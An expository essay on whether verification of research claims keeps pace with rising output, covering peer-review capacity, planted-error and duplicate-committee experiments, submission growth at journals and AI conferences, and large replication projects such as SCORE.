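# When research output outpaces verification, and what that means for overseeing AI-driven research

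## What it means for verification to keep pace with research

Other people can rely on a research claim only so far as someone has checked it. Production here means making research claims, in the form of papers, proofs, experimental results, and code with a stated effect. Verification means any procedure that yields evidence, beyond the claimant's word, on whether a claim is correct. Some verification happens by chance, as when a colleague notices an error in a talk. Much of the rest depends on verification institutions, which are standing arrangements such as peer review (journals asking other experts to assess a manuscript before publication), replication projects, audits, and retraction (a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper).

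Research production and verification draw on different resources, so they can grow at different speeds. Failed attempts to repeat published findings, a trade in fabricated papers and a shortage of willing reviewers had raised concern about this gap before generative AI. AI makes the concern more pressing because text, code and analysis have become much easier to produce, while some kinds of checking take as long as ever. AI agents also now do part of the research on AI systems, and people will have to decide how far to rely on the results.

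### The checks on a single claim

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) mentions a claim from exploratory psychology that turning a crank clockwise, rather than anticlockwise, makes people more open to new experience. This claim is a convenient example to follow through the system.

Authors are the first to check a result, when they decide whether it is solid enough to write up and where to send it. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, treat this self-screening as part of what makes peer review work. Authors lose time when a paper is rejected, so they tend not to send papers they privately think are weak to the most selective journals.

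A reviewer usually works from the manuscript. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) lists the steps needed to judge whether a paper's claims hold: find the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), test whether the evidence supports the claims, and ask whether the method suits the question. According to the estimate that Lewandowsky and Oberauer use, a psychology submission receives 1.6 reviews on average, at about five hours each, for a total of about eight hours of outside scrutiny.

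Once the paper is out, other people may use the claim. A laboratory that builds an experiment on the crank effect may find that nothing works. That failure is evidence of a sort, but often nobody outside the laboratory hears about it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) gives an example in which one researcher checks a paper's key lemma, another runs its code, and a reading group notices an unfair baseline. Each learns something useful, but the next reader finds these results scattered across private notes, code repositories and social media.

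Deliberate retesting comes in several forms, and researchers have long used the names for them interchangeably. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that has led large replication projects, adopted fixed definitions in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025):

- Reproducibility concerns the same question, the same data and the same analysis. Someone reruns the authors' code on the authors' recorded scores and gets the same numbers, or does not.
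- Robustness concerns the same data under other justifiable analyses, for instance a different rule for excluding participants.
- Replicability concerns the same question with independent data. New participants turn the cranks.

Rerunning an analysis can reveal a coding error, but a fluke in the original sample can survive both rerunning and reanalysis and appear only when someone collects new data. So a successful reproduction does not imply a successful replication, as the Center for Open Science points out. Replication also takes judgement. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a large project in which about half of the retested papers held up, gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed participants President Obama. A team repeating it today could show Obama again, the sitting president, or the leader of the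 participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the team thinks the original claim was.

If a paper fails a check, the journal may correct or retract it. But Lewandowsky and Oberauer cite evidence that people still believe retracted results, and that a published failure to replicate does not seem to slow a finding's citations.

### Four measures of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can refer to any of four quantities:

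- coverage, the share of claims that receive a given kind of check;
- depth, how thorough that check is;
- the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong claims that pass it;
- delay, the time from a claim's appearance to the result of the check.

An institution under pressure can hold one of these steady by giving up another. Suppose output grows by 20% a year, while verification capacity, meaning how much checking at a given depth people can do in a year, grows by 5%. If the two start out equal, coverage is multiplied each year by 1.05/1.20, or 0.875. After five years it is 0.875⁵, or about 51%.

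If the number of claims grows 20% a year and review capacity grows 5%, editors can still review everything, but by the fifth year the time available for each manuscript falls from eight hours to about four. Or they can keep giving every manuscript eight hours and let the queue grow. If 100 claims arrived in the starting year and reviewers could check them all, the next five years bring 893 more, against capacity for 580. That leaves a backlog of 313, or about two and a half years' work at the fifth year's rate. The 5% is only an illustration, but the 20% is close to the growth in submissions that large publishers have recently reported, according to Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*.

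*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) observes that if each researcher can write k times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the checking available per manuscript falls roughly as 1/k. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) presents an economic model in which readers have a fixed stock of attention. As the effort of writing approaches zero, the number of papers that readers verify stays the same and the share that they verify goes to zero. But if AI cuts the attention needed for a check proportionally faster than it cuts the effort of writing, readers in the model verify a wider range of authors again.

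Counting papers and reviewers can overstate or understate how well verification is keeping pace with research. Submissions often rise because there are more researchers, who can also review. In the simulation reported in *Science Utopia?* (2026), growth in the number of researchers increased submissions, but after ten years the reviews per active reviewer were still within a tenth of the baseline. Resubmissions, by contrast, add reviewing work without adding reviewers. Reviewers' growing tendency to decline invitations doesn't necessarily show a shortage. Achim notes that an acceptance rate describes responses to individual requests, and total capacity also depends on how many people editors can ask.

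Hours are also a poor measure of a review's depth. Achim separates depth from load, the reviewer time a review takes, because a broad project can take more hours than a narrow one and still get a shallower review. If papers grow in scope, a constant eight hours will allow only a shallower review of each.

None of these counts measures how many wrong claims get through. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often two committees disagree about the same submissions. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) reports that the 2021 round had five times as many submissions as the earlier one and the same disagreement rate. This is some evidence that review can stay consistent as submissions grow, but little evidence that its decisions are correct, since two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong. The false-acceptance rate is the hardest of the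 four measures to observe because it requires some other way of knowing which claims are wrong.

### What a steady filter lets through

Suppose reviewers do hold their standard. The quality of accepted work can still fall, because it also depends on what people submit. Write π for the share of submitted claims that are true, s for the share of true claims that pass the check, and f for the false-acceptance rate. Then

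share of accepted claims that are true = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The numerator counts true claims that pass and the denominator counts everything that passes. Take a check that passes 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and suppose that authors add 2,000 wrong claims to a pool of 1,000:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims submitted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| True at submission (π) | 300 (0.3) | 300 (0.1) |
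| True claims accepted (s = 0.8) | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong claims accepted (f = 0.3) | 210 | 810 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 53% | 23% |

In this example, the reviewers are as good as before and still reach every submission, so coverage, depth and the false-acceptance rate are unchanged. But the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper is correct falls from 53% to less than one in four. To restore it to 53%, reviewers would have to cut the false-acceptance rate from 30% to about 8%.

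The formula generalizes one in Ioannidis (2005), *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, where the filter is a test of statistical significance. In that version, s is the study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, and f is the 5% chance of a positive result when no effect exists. Ioannidis's example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that are truly associated with schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the test has roughly a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. Passing the test raises the odds about twelvefold, but they remain low because so little selection came before it.

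In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks*, the political scientist Briggs gives a reason to expect π to fall. When theory and testing were expensive, the existence of a paper was evidence that its author thought the question worth pursuing. Papers that are cheap to produce are weaker evidence of this. Briggs also expects much of the new cheap research to be good, so how far π moves is an open empirical question.

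Objections to the conclusion in Ioannidis's title affect how the formula should be used. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but found the proof partly circular, because the model assumes from the start that studies carry little evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the framework sorts hypotheses into true and false, and that critics consider its assumed inputs too pessimistic. These objections concern particular inputs and the all-or-nothing notion of truth. The arithmetic is valid for any inputs, but the inputs must come from elsewhere, and the 53% and 23% above are not estimates for any field.

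A second check helps a good deal. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. If someone replicated all 1,050 accepted claims in the table's second column, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about 192 true claims and 40 wrong ones would survive, so 83% of the survivors would be true. This would take 1,050 replications, and it assumes that they don't repeat the first check's mistakes.

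### Whether everything needs checking

That effort looks wasteful if nobody was going to use the wrong papers anyway. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni makes this case in *There are two kinds of problems in the world*, published in Experimental History. In a weak-link problem, the outcome depends on the worst items. Food safety is an example, so it makes sense for inspectors to keep out anything dangerous. In a strong-link problem, the outcome depends on the best items, and the bad ones barely matter. Music is an example, because listeners play what they love and never hear the rest. A licensing board for songs would mostly block the interesting ones.

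Mastroianni holds that science is a strong-link problem. Better theories displaced phlogiston and the luminiferous ether without a gatekeeper. In his view, peer review takes about 15,000 years of collective effort annually and tends to reject novel and risky work along with bad work. He also considers large replication projects beside the point, because most of the studies they retest never mattered. Applied to the table, his argument would be that science has lost little except some time spent searching, because both columns contain the same 240 true accepted claims.

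Lewandowsky and Oberauer reach a related conclusion by simulation. They model scientists who run 100 experiments in a world where 9% of possible experiments would find a real effect. The scientists either replicate every significant result before publishing it, or publish at once and let the community replicate only what it finds interesting. Both regimes discover about as many true and interesting effects, but replicating first takes around ten extra experiments, and nearly 40% more experimental effort when a very good theory guides the search. Publishing first burdens reviewers, who receive 11.75 findings on average. At a generous 16 hours each, reviewing them would take 188 hours, which Lewandowsky and Oberauer think is less than ten replications would take.

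This is a good argument against checking everything to the same depth. But it depends on people leaving unchecked claims alone, or at least treating them as provisional, and the evidence for that is weaker. In the debate published as *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021), Richard Shiffrin maintains that most papers with unlikely results are ignored. Joachim Vandekerckhove replies that a lack of follow-up papers is equally consistent with other laboratories having tried, failed at some expense, and never published the failure.

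Kuhle's model helps show where the disagreement lies. In the model, a reader gains V from using a correct result and suffers damage D from using a wrong one. Checking a paper is better than trusting it only if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by D, exceeds the cost of the check. If D is close to zero, as it is for a dull song, checking is hardly ever worthwhile. In effect, Mastroianni argues that D is small across science, at least in the long run.

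In some areas, verification plainly does not keep pace with research. E.-J. Wagenmakers, another participant in the debate, cites the study that linked vaccination to autism, which did real harm even after others had discredited it and the journal had retracted it. He also cites behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues steer what people do minutes or months later. Wagenmakers argues that a whole subfield built on its own false positives for decades. Shiffrin replies that sensible mentors would steer students away from such effects, and that the damage to science was modest. That may be right about science as a whole, but some researchers still spent years on the work. The reply also does not address the vaccine case, which Shiffrin's general rule treats as an exception.

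Mastroianni concedes that frauds can mislead for a while and that sorting good ideas from bad can take longer than a human lifetime. That wait may be tolerable for a theory of the ether, but a doctor choosing a drug or an engineer building on a reported result acts before it is over. The strong-link defence therefore fails where people rely on errors before anyone has found them. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognise this problem and single out clinical trials as the serious case. In their simulation, wholesale fraud also does harm, because when every first-round result is an invented positive, honest replicators run more experiments and end up certifying more flukes.

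As a remedy, they propose publishing unreplicated findings provisionally, with an open invitation to replicate them and an embargo of perhaps a year on citation and media coverage. The embargo would keep most people from using a result until someone had tested it, provided that happened within the year. A finding that nobody retested would still enter the permanent record, with a note that it had attracted no interest in replication.

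## Peer review when submissions grow faster than reviewers

Almost every journal article goes through peer review, usually before anyone has tried to build on the result. The effect of a surge in submissions on the literature depends on what reviewers do with each paper and how often they catch its flaws.

### What a reviewer checks

Most reviewers work only from the manuscript. Richard Smith, who edited the medical journal BMJ for 13 years, writes in *Peer review* (2006) that it is extremely rare for a reviewer to request the raw data, repeat the analyses and check every reference. The BMJ's conditions of submission let editors ask for the data behind a study, but they did so only once or twice, and found raw data difficult, slow and expensive to go through. Reviewers therefore take the authors' word for what happened in the laboratory or the clinic, and they catch fraud mainly by luck.

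Honest mistakes can get through in the same way. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on epidemiology, gives the hypothetical example of an author who means to report a relative risk of 1.07 (a 7% higher risk) but prints 1.70. Someone would probably notice if this were the main result. But a typical study reports dozens of estimates, and a later policy analysis may use any of them. Reviewers seldom have the data or code to recompute these numbers, and would not have time to do so.

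*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form that reviewers filled in for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and only those who chose 5 stated that they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details. The description of 3, "fairly confident", included a statement that the reviewer had not checked these details carefully.

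### Planted errors

Several researchers have measured how much reviewers catch by putting known errors into a paper and counting how many the reviewers reported. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They tested whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports improved the reviews, and found that neither did. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and the averages across the groups ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1.

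Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger version with 607 BMJ reviewers. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught training package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers in turn. Each paper contained nine major and five minor methodological errors. Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, followed by 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Between 418 and 522 reviewers reported on each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so these averages are fairly precise.

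Journals usually assign more than one reviewer to a paper, which helps. If two reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of catching any given error, together they would catch 51% of errors. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to spot than others, and a second reviewer adds little when both catch the same obvious ones. Schroter and colleagues' reviewers caught biased randomization (a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments) more often than any other error.

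Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, has objected to this way of counting. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh described reviewing a paper for the BMJ without knowing that it was a test with eight planted errors. Greenhalgh named three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller list on request, which the journal never asked for. Counting errors would give this review three out of eight, although the reviewer had done everything an editor needed.

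This is a fair criticism of the averages, but it applies mainly to reviewers who reject a paper. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' study who did not recommend rejection had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomization, against more than 60% of those who recommended rejection. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection matter most for the false-acceptance rate, because they were willing to let the paper go forward. All the planted errors were in the text, and a fault visible only in the data or the code would have been harder to find.

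### Two committees for the same paper

Machine-learning conferences have also measured how far a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and gave each paper to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. The NeurIPS 2021 organisers repeated the test on a larger sample, without telling the committees that the papers had duplicates.

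| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The chance figures come from the formula 2p(1 − p), which gives the expected share of papers on which two committees will disagree if each accepts a share p at random. For p = 0.25, this is 37.5%. The committees did better than chance, but another committee would have rejected about half of the papers they accepted. The disagreement rates for the two years are even closer than they appear in the table. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements. Without them, the 2021 disagreement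 rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%.

Much of this disagreement is honest difference of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for the reviewer's general severity, and a part for that reviewer's own view of the paper. After they removed severity, the shared and personal parts were almost exactly equal. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, and senior area chairs about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of answers, they described the paper as borderline. But in some of the other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

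Committees can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations seven years later as a rough test of correctness. Among accepted papers, review scores had no relation to citations. Among rejected papers later published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at recognising weak papers but poor at picking out the best. Citations measure influence more than truth, though, so the false-acceptance rate at these conferences is still unknown.

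### How many submissions, and how many reviewers

Those experiments predate the latest increase in submissions. Achim collects the figures from the publishers' own reports. RELX, which owns Elsevier, reported 3.5 million article submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, a rise of about 20%. Springer Nature reported growth of more than 30%, to 3.1 million in 2025. The preprint server arXiv, where authors post papers without peer review, counted 248,823 submissions in 2024 and 284,486 in 2025, a rise of 14.3%. For most of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by about 4–6% a year. The publishers' totals somewhat exaggerate the growth in new research if more papers are being resubmitted elsewhere after rejection, because each journal counts the paper again. The totals are still a reasonable measure of workload, since reviewers also have to read the paper again.

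Meanwhile, editors find it harder to recruit reviewers. Achim cites data from Silverchair, a publishing-technology company, showing that reviewers on a major submission system accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. This decline began long before generative AI. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

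The same data show that while the share of invitations accepted halved, the number of invitations more than doubled. At the 2018 rate, 100 invitations would yield 43 acceptances, and at the 2024 rate, 200 would yield 44. These figures suggest that reviewers agreed to at least as many reviews as before, but had more submissions to cover.

Large conferences have grown faster than journals and publish better counts. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to the organisers' account cited in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) takes the following figures from the official records of NeurIPS and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The reviewers-per-submission column is the number of reviewers divided by the number of submissions.

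| | Submissions | Reviewers listed | Reviewers per submission | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 1.23 | 11.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 1.58 | 14.1 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 15,671 | 13,640 | 0.87 | 11.2 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 0.95 | 13.0 |

At both conferences, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers, but the number of area chairs, who are supposed to notice careless reviews, did not.

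AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence, expanded even more. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and that the organisers tripled the programme committee to 28,000 people. After the organisers removed submissions that broke the rules, each of the remaining 22,977 papers got at least two human reviews, plus one from an AI system.

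Such expansions are hard to repeat every year. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites 19,525 valid submissions to ICLR 2026, from the conference's retrospective, and 21,674 reviewers, from its fact sheet. That is 68% more submissions but only 18% more listed reviewers than in 2025, so the number of reviewers per submission fell from about 1.6 to 1.1. The organisers may have counted at slightly different stages in the two years, but the gap between the two growth rates is large.

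### How the shortage can feed itself

More submissions strain peer review, and in the model that Bergstrom and Gross published in PLOS Biology in February 2026, a strained review system attracts still more submissions. The model has one selective journal, with room for a share k of all manuscripts, and a large journal that publishes everything else.

Each author has a manuscript of quality θ, which varies between authors on a standard bell curve. Authors don't know θ, but they have a private impression X, equal to θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ_X. An author who submits to the selective journal loses c in effort and delay, and gains v if the paper is published there. Reviewers don't know θ either. They give the paper a score Y, equal to θ plus a random error with standard deviation σ_Y, and the journal accepts every paper that scores above a threshold.

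Rank the authors from 0 to 1 by their private impressions, and write a(q) for the chance that the paper of the author at rank q gets in. Two conditions then fix the outcome. The author-rationality condition is that people submit only if the gamble pays, so for the author q̂ who is just willing to try,

v · a(q̂) = c.

The capacity-filling condition is that the journal fills its pages. Adding up the acceptance chances of everyone from q̂ to the top must give k:

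∫ a(q) dq = k, taken from q̂ to 1.

Bergstrom and Gross illustrate the model with k = 0.2, v/c = 5 and σ_X = σ_Y = 1. The marginal author then has a one-in-five chance of acceptance. Solving the two conditions numerically shows that about 55% of authors submit, so the journal accepts 20 of every 55 papers submitted. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Reward relative to cost (v/c) | Review noise (σ_Y) | Share of authors who submit | Acceptance rate |
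|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 55% | 36% |
| 5 | 2 | 65% | 31% |
| 10 | 1 | 74% | 27% |
| 10 | rises with load, to about 1.1 | 77% | 26% |

In the second row, review is noisier, so a paper's fate depends less on its quality and more authors with middling papers decide they might get lucky. In the third row, publication is worth twice as much relative to the effort of submitting. This could happen because hiring committees put more weight on the journal's name, or because manuscripts become easier to write.

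The last row includes the feedback loop. Bergstrom and Gross assume that editors ask their most accurate reviewers first. As submissions rise, editors must give those reviewers more work or invite less accurate ones, and either way the review noise, σ_Y, increases. In one of their illustrations, σ_Y equals 0.25 plus the square root of the share of papers under review. When that share is 55%, σ_Y is almost exactly the same as in the first row. When v/c doubles, the share first jumps to 74%, which raises σ_Y to about 1.11. The extra noise leads more authors to submit, and the share settles at around 77%.

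With these numbers, the loop adds only about three percentage points to a rise of 19. Most of the increase comes directly from the change in incentives. The loop would be stronger if noise rose more steeply with load, but Bergstrom and Gross think the system is unlikely to unravel to the point where every author submits everything.

Having several journals of the same rank adds to the load because authors can try each in turn. In the extreme case where authors know exactly how good their papers are and never run out of journals, only the best 20% submit, and all of them eventually get published. Reviewers don't permanently screen out any of these papers, but their work is still necessary because the prospect of repeated rejection deters everyone else from submitting. With v/c = 5, the weakest submitted paper has a one-in-five chance at each journal, so it takes five submissions on average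 to get published. In the simulation in *Science Utopia?*, resubmission alone raised the load to 6.64 reviews per active reviewer, roughly three times the baseline.

The model takes manuscript quality as given, so authors never respond to lax review by writing worse papers. It also describes which papers go to a selective journal, not how many papers exist, so it cannot explain on its own why a publisher's total across all its journals rises by 20% or 30% in a year.

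### Whether crowded review is less accurate

The loop depends on review getting noisier as submissions rise, but the evidence for that is weak. The two NeurIPS experiments found no increase in noise.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, studied ICLR over a longer period, using the public scores of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, when yearly submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. Huang separated the variation in scores between papers from the variation between reviewers of the same paper, then simulated two committees and counted how often they would disagree. The estimated disagreement rate was between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. If the simulated committees always have two reviewers, disagreement rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of that rise disappears when Huang includes withdrawn papers, which were a quarter of the total by 2025. The method understates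 disagreement when checked against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment (21.9% against 26.6%), though this affects the level more than the trend.

These results may count less against Bergstrom and Gross than they seem to, because the conference recruited more reviewers as it grew. NeurIPS had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 papers in 2014 and more than 8,000 for 9,122 papers in 2021, or about 0.88 reviewers per paper in both years. The comparison shows that a conference can grow fivefold without its reviewing becoming less consistent if the number of reviewers grows at the same rate. It does not test what happens when reviewers become scarcer, as they now are at many journals.

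AAAI's expansion also raises the question of who the new reviewers are. If a committee triples in one year, at least two-thirds of its members must be new. They may be just as good as the former members, since the 75,000 authors who submitted to the conference presumably included many capable reviewers whom nobody had asked before. If so, the assumption behind the loop fails. But if the newcomers are less experienced, a comparison of two committees might not reveal it, because the organisers would draw both from the same pool and both could miss the same errors. Schroter and colleagues' results suggest that short training courses are unlikely to solve the problem, although according to Smith, most of the reviewers in the BMJ's training work had been reviewing for years and may have been set in their habits.

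AAAI has shown that a conference can find enough people to send every eligible paper to at least two reviewers, so coverage can keep up with very fast growth. But the committee's size doesn't indicate how often it accepts papers it should reject. Repeating the BMJ's planted-error test on an expanded committee would address that question directly, which neither NeurIPS experiment did.

### Limits, unreviewed rejections and tiers

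Conferences have started to limit submissions. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that ICLR will cap each author at 20 submissions for its 2027 conference, and that CVPR, a computer-vision conference, has set its cap at 25. ICLR also restricts authors who have never published at a major venue. Without the cap, newcomers could get around this restriction by adding an established researcher as co-author to any number of papers. Both measures should reduce reviewers' load, but they also screen people by their record, and a newcomer's paper may be as sound as anyone else's.

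ICLR also expects each submission to supply a reviewer from among its authors, so reviewing capacity should grow with the number of submissions. By the conference's count, about a fifth of its 2026 submissions did not supply one.

arXiv has no reviewers to protect, but it has volunteer moderators who screen what authors post. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. In 2026 arXiv went further and capped the number of papers that an individual may submit, a decision that, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports, sharpened the argument about AI and low-quality papers. The rule on surveys relieves arXiv partly by passing the work to journals and conferences, which are short of reviewers themselves.

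Journals cannot easily copy these caps. The US National Institutes of Health limits each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, but it is a single funder. Meg Patterson, a public-health researcher quoted in Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), points out that there are thousands of journals and that publishers cannot track the submissions each one receives.

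A journal can still reject a paper without sending it to reviewers. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, if there is only one journal, everyone benefits when the editor rejects the least promising papers at a glance, because readers get better articles, authors waste less effort and reviewers have less to read. Competing journals have less incentive to do this because they share the same reviewers. A journal that sends out a doubtful paper gets the whole benefit of the review but shares the burden on reviewers with the other journals. Bergstrom and Gross conclude that competing journals reject too few papers at this stage.

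The benefit also depends on how well the editor can judge a paper at a glance. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected a paper, without criticizing it, because submissions had outgrown the journal's reviewing capacity. If editors choose which papers to reject this way without regard to quality, they save reviewers' time but reject good papers as readily as weak ones, and authors get no feedback before submitting to the next journal. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts in six months for one other journal alone and was declining more requests than ever.

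Other remedies aim to reduce how often the same work is reviewed. Bergstrom and Gross favour passing a rejected paper's reviews on to the next journal, and having editors judge revised papers themselves instead of sending them out again. They also consider paying reviewers, since a journal that pays can recruit more of them when submissions rise. Recent trials of modest payments have made review faster, but people who now review out of duty may find the fee too small and stop.

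Patterson and a colleague, Jay Maddock, propose two tiers of review. An AI system would review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys and systematic reviews (structured summaries of all the research on a question), and these papers would carry a label or appear in a companion journal. Human experts would concentrate on experiments, long-term studies and other complex work. People would also re-review a random sample from the AI tier, and the journal would use any discrepancies to adjust the AI system.

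This would save a lot of reviewing time, but it sorts papers by how hard they are to check, not by how much harm an error would do. Doctors often rely on systematic reviews when choosing treatments, so some papers in the lighter tier would be among the most consequential. The random audit would also be hard to interpret if the auditors were ordinary reviewers, who found about three in ten major errors in the BMJ tests. A low rate of discrepancies might just mean that the reviewers and the machine missed the same errors. The journal could measure how many errors each misses by adding papers with known errors to the sample.

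## Replication: how much is retested and what survives

Planting errors in a manuscript tests what reviewers notice. Replication can expose errors that aren't visible in the manuscript, but it takes far more work than a review, and researchers have attempted it systematically only in the past fifteen years or so.

### How the replication crisis came to light

In 2005, Ioannidis blamed unreliable published findings on small studies, flexible analyses, financial interests and the number of teams chasing the same significant result, as well as on low starting odds. Psychologists had an example a few years later, when Daryl Bem published nine experiments that reported evidence of precognition, an influence of future events on the present. According to *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology*, many researchers worried that the ordinary freedom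 to choose designs and analyses was producing false positives throughout the field. Other teams failed to replicate Bem's results, and around the same time the psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to fabricating data.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on its repeats of 100 published experiments. Only 36% of the findings replicated by the conventional statistical criterion, according to *Four erroneous beliefs thwarting more trustworthy research*. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) cites a higher success rate for a larger set of psychology studies, 64% across 307 systematic replications, with effects about two-thirds as large as the originals.

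Errington and colleagues also describe earlier replication failures in medical research. The drug companies Bayer and Amgen had reported that only 25% and 11%, respectively, of the promising studies they retested held up, but they released too little detail for anyone to tell why. The ALS Therapy Development Institute used mice to test more than 100 potential drugs that had reportedly slowed the disease, and none worked. Eight of these drugs had failed in clinical trials that cost millions and involved thousands of patients.

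The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, repeated 50 laboratory experiments from 23 prominent papers. For findings that reported an effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the originals. Of these replications, 43% were statistically significant in the same direction, when about 87% should have been if they were consistent with the originals. Findings of no effect held up more often, with 12 of 15 passing at least three of the project's five tests, compared with 39 of 97 positive findings.

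### What the SCORE programme found

Each of these projects covered one field. The largest test so far, published in Nature in April 2026, covered the social and behavioural sciences. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the programme, Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), to find out whether people or machines could predict which findings would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 from 62 journals, and put different subsets through three kinds of check.

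| Check | Papers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility (same data, same analysis) | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness (same data, other reasonable analyses) | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion |
| Replicability (new or independent data) | 164 | 49% of papers replicated |

In the replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Andrew Tyner and 291 co-authors, each team wrote a plan for a good-faith test of the original claim, using the original materials where it could get them. Independent reviewers, and often an author of the original paper, criticized the plan before the team registered it and began. Some teams recruited new participants, and others found existing data that the original authors had not used. The two approaches had similar success rates, 47.8% of papers with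 new participants and 51.4% with existing data.

The teams tested 274 claims from the 164 papers, and 151 of the claims (55.1%) had a statistically significant result in the original direction. The rate by paper is lower, at 49.3%, because it weights each paper equally, however many of its claims a team tested. Most of the papers that did not replicate showed no significant effect when retested, but about 10% of all papers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

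Effects were also smaller in the replications. Where Tyner and colleagues could convert them to a correlation, r (from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one), the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one variable that goes with variation in the other, so a typical claimed relationship accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and 1% in the replications.

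Whether a study "replicated" depends partly on the definition. Suppose the original reported r = 0.25, and a replication with 545 participants, the median sample in SCORE, finds r = 0.10. The new estimate's margin of error runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. That range excludes zero, so the replication succeeds by the usual significance test, but it fails if the original figure must fall within the new margin of error. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The lowest rate came from the margin-of-error test in this example. The highest came from pooling the old and new data and asking whether the combined effect was significant, which favours success because every original study was positive.

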